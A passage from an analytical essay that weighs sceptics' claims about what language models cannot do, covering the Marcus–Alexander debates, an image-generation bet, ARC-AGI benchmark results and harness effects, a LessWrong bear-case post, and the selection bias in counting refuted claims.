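Marcus argued from examples and did not claim to have a theorem. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages to complete. When a passage described two trophies and then another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment" in the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from data, and said that so far the experiment had failed. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he argued that such failures occur because language models lack cognitive models of the world, and that more text only makes them better at matching patterns of words.

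Scott Alexander gave the same passages to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, he counted five to seven correct, depending on how strictly they were marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave the newer version four and a half. He concluded that each new model corrects the last one's errors, but added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about a missing ingredient.

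Ernest Davis, who worked with Marcus on the tests, pointed out that Alexander had retested only the passages that GPT-2 got wrong, so he couldn't see whether GPT-3 had become worse at others. Even an unchanged model would seem to improve on such a retest. If it had a half chance of getting each question right, it would get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try. When Davis reran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but saw "zero qualitative change".

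In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objected that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. Suppose that GPT-2 solves 20 per cent of these problems and GPT-3 solves 40. Marcus expected further gains, so he needed to explain why they would stop before 100. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had offered "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. Failures can provide evidence without proof, as he said. But his theory that the models lacked a world model rested mostly on those failures, so it gave no independent reason to think that a larger model would lack one too.

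Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, also asked Marcus to name something that a future "GPT-10" would do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh, he would post a video admitting he was wrong. He specified a class of models and a task, but no score. Developers never built a model that was only a bigger GPT-3. They added training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning, so a current model that discusses novels well doesn't show whether Marcus was wrong.

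Alexander also gave five probabilities, and Marcus answered each:

| Alexander's statement | Alexander | Marcus in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model will be significantly better, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague about what counts as deep learning |
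| The first system that most people call artificial general intelligence (AGI) will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague about "descend" |
| It will also need no paradigm shift centred on adding symbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Only the first two have a date. The first is hard to dispute now, and the second has no agreed test. The others depend on when people agree that AGI exists, and they don't agree. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

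Even an agreed date for AGI might not settle the fourth statement. In a November 2026 interview reported in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Marcus said that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 while telling the public that they only made the models bigger. He counts this surrounding software, called a harness, as the hybrid AI he had proposed. The column cites an estimate that 98.4 per cent of the leaked Claude Code software is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But it also notes that the rules in 1980s expert systems contained the specialist's knowledge, whereas a harness manages permissions, tools and memory, and the model supplies the knowledge.

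Marcus's emphasis has changed too. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI and that models trained to reason would probably do well only where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) is mainly about money. In it, he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He still says LLMs lack reliability, but allows that they may be improving, and worries that they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". That worry is about cost and speed, and it could be justified even if no task is permanently beyond LLMs.

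### Five pictures

One part of the dispute led to a testable bet. In 2022 DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often attached the right features to the wrong objects. Marcus said such systems had hit a wall at compositionality, the ability to combine parts into the right whole. Vitor, a reader of Alexander's blog, thought that fixing the problem would take a real model of the world and might be as hard as building general AI.

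*Gary Marcus*, a page in an online archive of the blog, quotes the terms of their bet. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts and have it make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail.

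The terms of Alexander's bet test whether a model can ever do the task, not whether it does so reliably. A model with only a 20 per cent chance of getting each image right has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one of ten right, which gives Alexander a 99 per cent chance of winning.

Alexander claimed to have won the bet after three months, using images from Google's Imagen, but Marcus disputed this. In 2025 Alexander claimed victory again with GPT-4o. Marcus called the bet a straw man and said the prompts might have entered the training data, since they had been public for years. Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of similar difficulty. If so, Vitor's version of the claim was wrong, because image models passed the test while people still disputed whether general AI existed.

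Alexander's forecast did less well than the bet. He had expected a new DALL-E that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve all of these problems within a year or two. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. GPT-4o instead produces images autoregressively, within the same network that handles text, and this change in design may have mattered more than any change in size.

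### ARC-AGI

Chollet expected LLMs to fail at ARC-AGI because he thought they could not recombine what they had stored. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Chollet reported in December 2024 that four years of progress had raised scores only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent.

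ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, held out for a shorter time. Reported scores went from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the tests.)

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.50 per cent at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored between 97 and 100 per cent. Like Astra's higher score, these results may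 depend on the harness used.

Sceptics reply that reasoning training and harnesses, not scaling, closed the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) makes part of this argument in its headline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the standard harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. The test conditions therefore caused some of the failure.

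But neither setting contains any information about how to play. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent with Astra, and that improvement must come from the model. Long deliberation doesn't explain the rest either, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's memory features even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

The sceptics have a stronger case about scaling. OpenAI has not published how much of Astra's improvement came from size and how much from reinforcement learning or other changes, so outsiders cannot attribute it to scale. The slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o suggests that larger pretraining runs alone were a poor way to solve these puzzles. None of these scores refutes a claim limited to pretrained models that answer at once. However, results on tests designed by its best-known defender count heavily against the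 broader claim that systems built on LLMs cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

ARC Prize also tested its staff's prediction that even a model that solved the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 96 per cent of levels, Astra used fewer moves than the median person who completed them. Astra also invented a compact notation for the state of each game and the steps of its plans. Critics had expected that people would have to build such symbols into the system. However, a model's notes don't reveal exactly how it chooses its moves.

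High scores on one version of ARC-AGI have not guaranteed high scores on the next. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. Developers can train on puzzles similar to the published ones, so a model may get good at a type of puzzle without getting much better at handling new things. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, so Marcus's doubt about less tidy problems remains open. The scores do, however, contradict Afifi-Sabet's claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) that no LLM had come close to hitting the mark.

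### A bear case from March 2025

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is more useful than most sceptical writing because it makes many predictions, some with dates. Ruthenis argued that LLMs solve problems whose solutions, or similar ones, are in the training data. Larger models would store more of these solutions as templates, but would still go wrong on long tasks that take them far from anything they had memorised.

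| Prediction | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2025 | Too early by months |
| Much longer chains of thought will not lead to mathematics being "solved" | No date | Looks weaker, but undefined |
| OpenAI will use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products | No date | Largely right |
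| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | By 2029 | Wrong for the models with those names |
| Reinforcement learning will not help much where answers are hard to check | No date | Unresolved |
| Current methods will not lead to AGI or to agents with broad scope | The 2030s | Not due |

On FrontierMath, Ruthenis was too optimistic about the date. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored about 40 per cent on the main set and 15 per cent on Tier 4, a harder set added after the post. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98 per cent on Tier 4 for Astra. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. This is far from solving mathematics, but it is hard to explain as retrieval of a known solution. Ruthenis deserves credit for saying in advance that if mathematics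 were solved, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold.

The prediction about GPT-5 and its successors is hard to score because the names no longer mean what Ruthenis meant by them. GPT-5 came out as a system that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model, much as Ruthenis expected. But Ruthenis used "GPT-6" to mean a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said how large Astra is. If the prediction is about products, the jump from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.5 and Astra refutes it, unless that counts as one of the "meaningless benchmark jumps" Ruthenis also predicted. If it is about pretraining at that scale, nobody has tested it.

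The post also argues that if LLMs had any real generality, developers would not need elaborate harnesses, because a crude agent built in early 2023 would already have shown it. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against this inference. Two memory settings raised one model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, so a poor harness can hide much of what a model can do.

### Which claims get counted

One success refutes a claim of incapacity, but only a proof can confirm it. Nearly all the claims that events have settled will therefore have failed, however good the sceptics are, so cases like these do not show that claims of incapacity in general nearly always fail.

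Suppose people make 100 claims that a class of models cannot do some task, and 40 of them are true. If researchers refute half of the remaining false claims every two years, they will have refuted 45 after four years. Every claim settled by then will have been false, yet 40 of the 55 still unsettled, or 73 per cent, will be true. To estimate how often such claims fail, someone would have to record them as people make them and count the ones that nobody has refuted.

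Failed claims are also easier to remember. Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. People repeat this prediction because Deep Blue discredited it. No result counts as refuting the claim that a model lacks genuine comprehension, so nobody can score that claim.

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name it now and agree to change their mind if a model crosses it. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, himself thought around 2021 that training on next-token prediction could not produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now says he was wrong. He also discusses the claim that a model cannot do better than its training data. Models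 trained on chess games between weak players have played better than any of those players. A likely reason is that the players made different mistakes, so the most common move in a position was often a good one.

Carlini goes too far when he writes that clear limits don't exist. Several have held up well, though they apply to narrow classes:

- Perceptrons with small detectors still cannot compute parity on large images, and never will.
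- Transformers that have to answer in one pass still have great trouble learning parity on long strings, and sensitivity gives a good explanation.
- Length generalization is still poor without a chain of thought, as the seven-theory comparison found on most of its tasks.

People seldom mention these when they discuss the sceptics' record, partly because models with a chain of thought can often avoid the limit.

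Optimistic forecasts have failed too. Carlini quotes Minsky as saying in the 1970s that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky had been too pessimistic about networks with many layers and far too optimistic about AI as a whole. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. According to Vitor, Alexander predicted in 2020 that language models would have around 100 trillion parameters by 2022, several hundred times as many as GPT-3. These forecasts could fail because they had dates. Optimistic forecasts without dates are not counted as failures, and neither are vague sceptical claims.

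Alexander has since made a forecast that is easier to check. In 2023 he gave a 30 per cent chance that in 2028 Marcus would still be able to find three fairly normal situations in which the most advanced language models, more than half the time, make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make.
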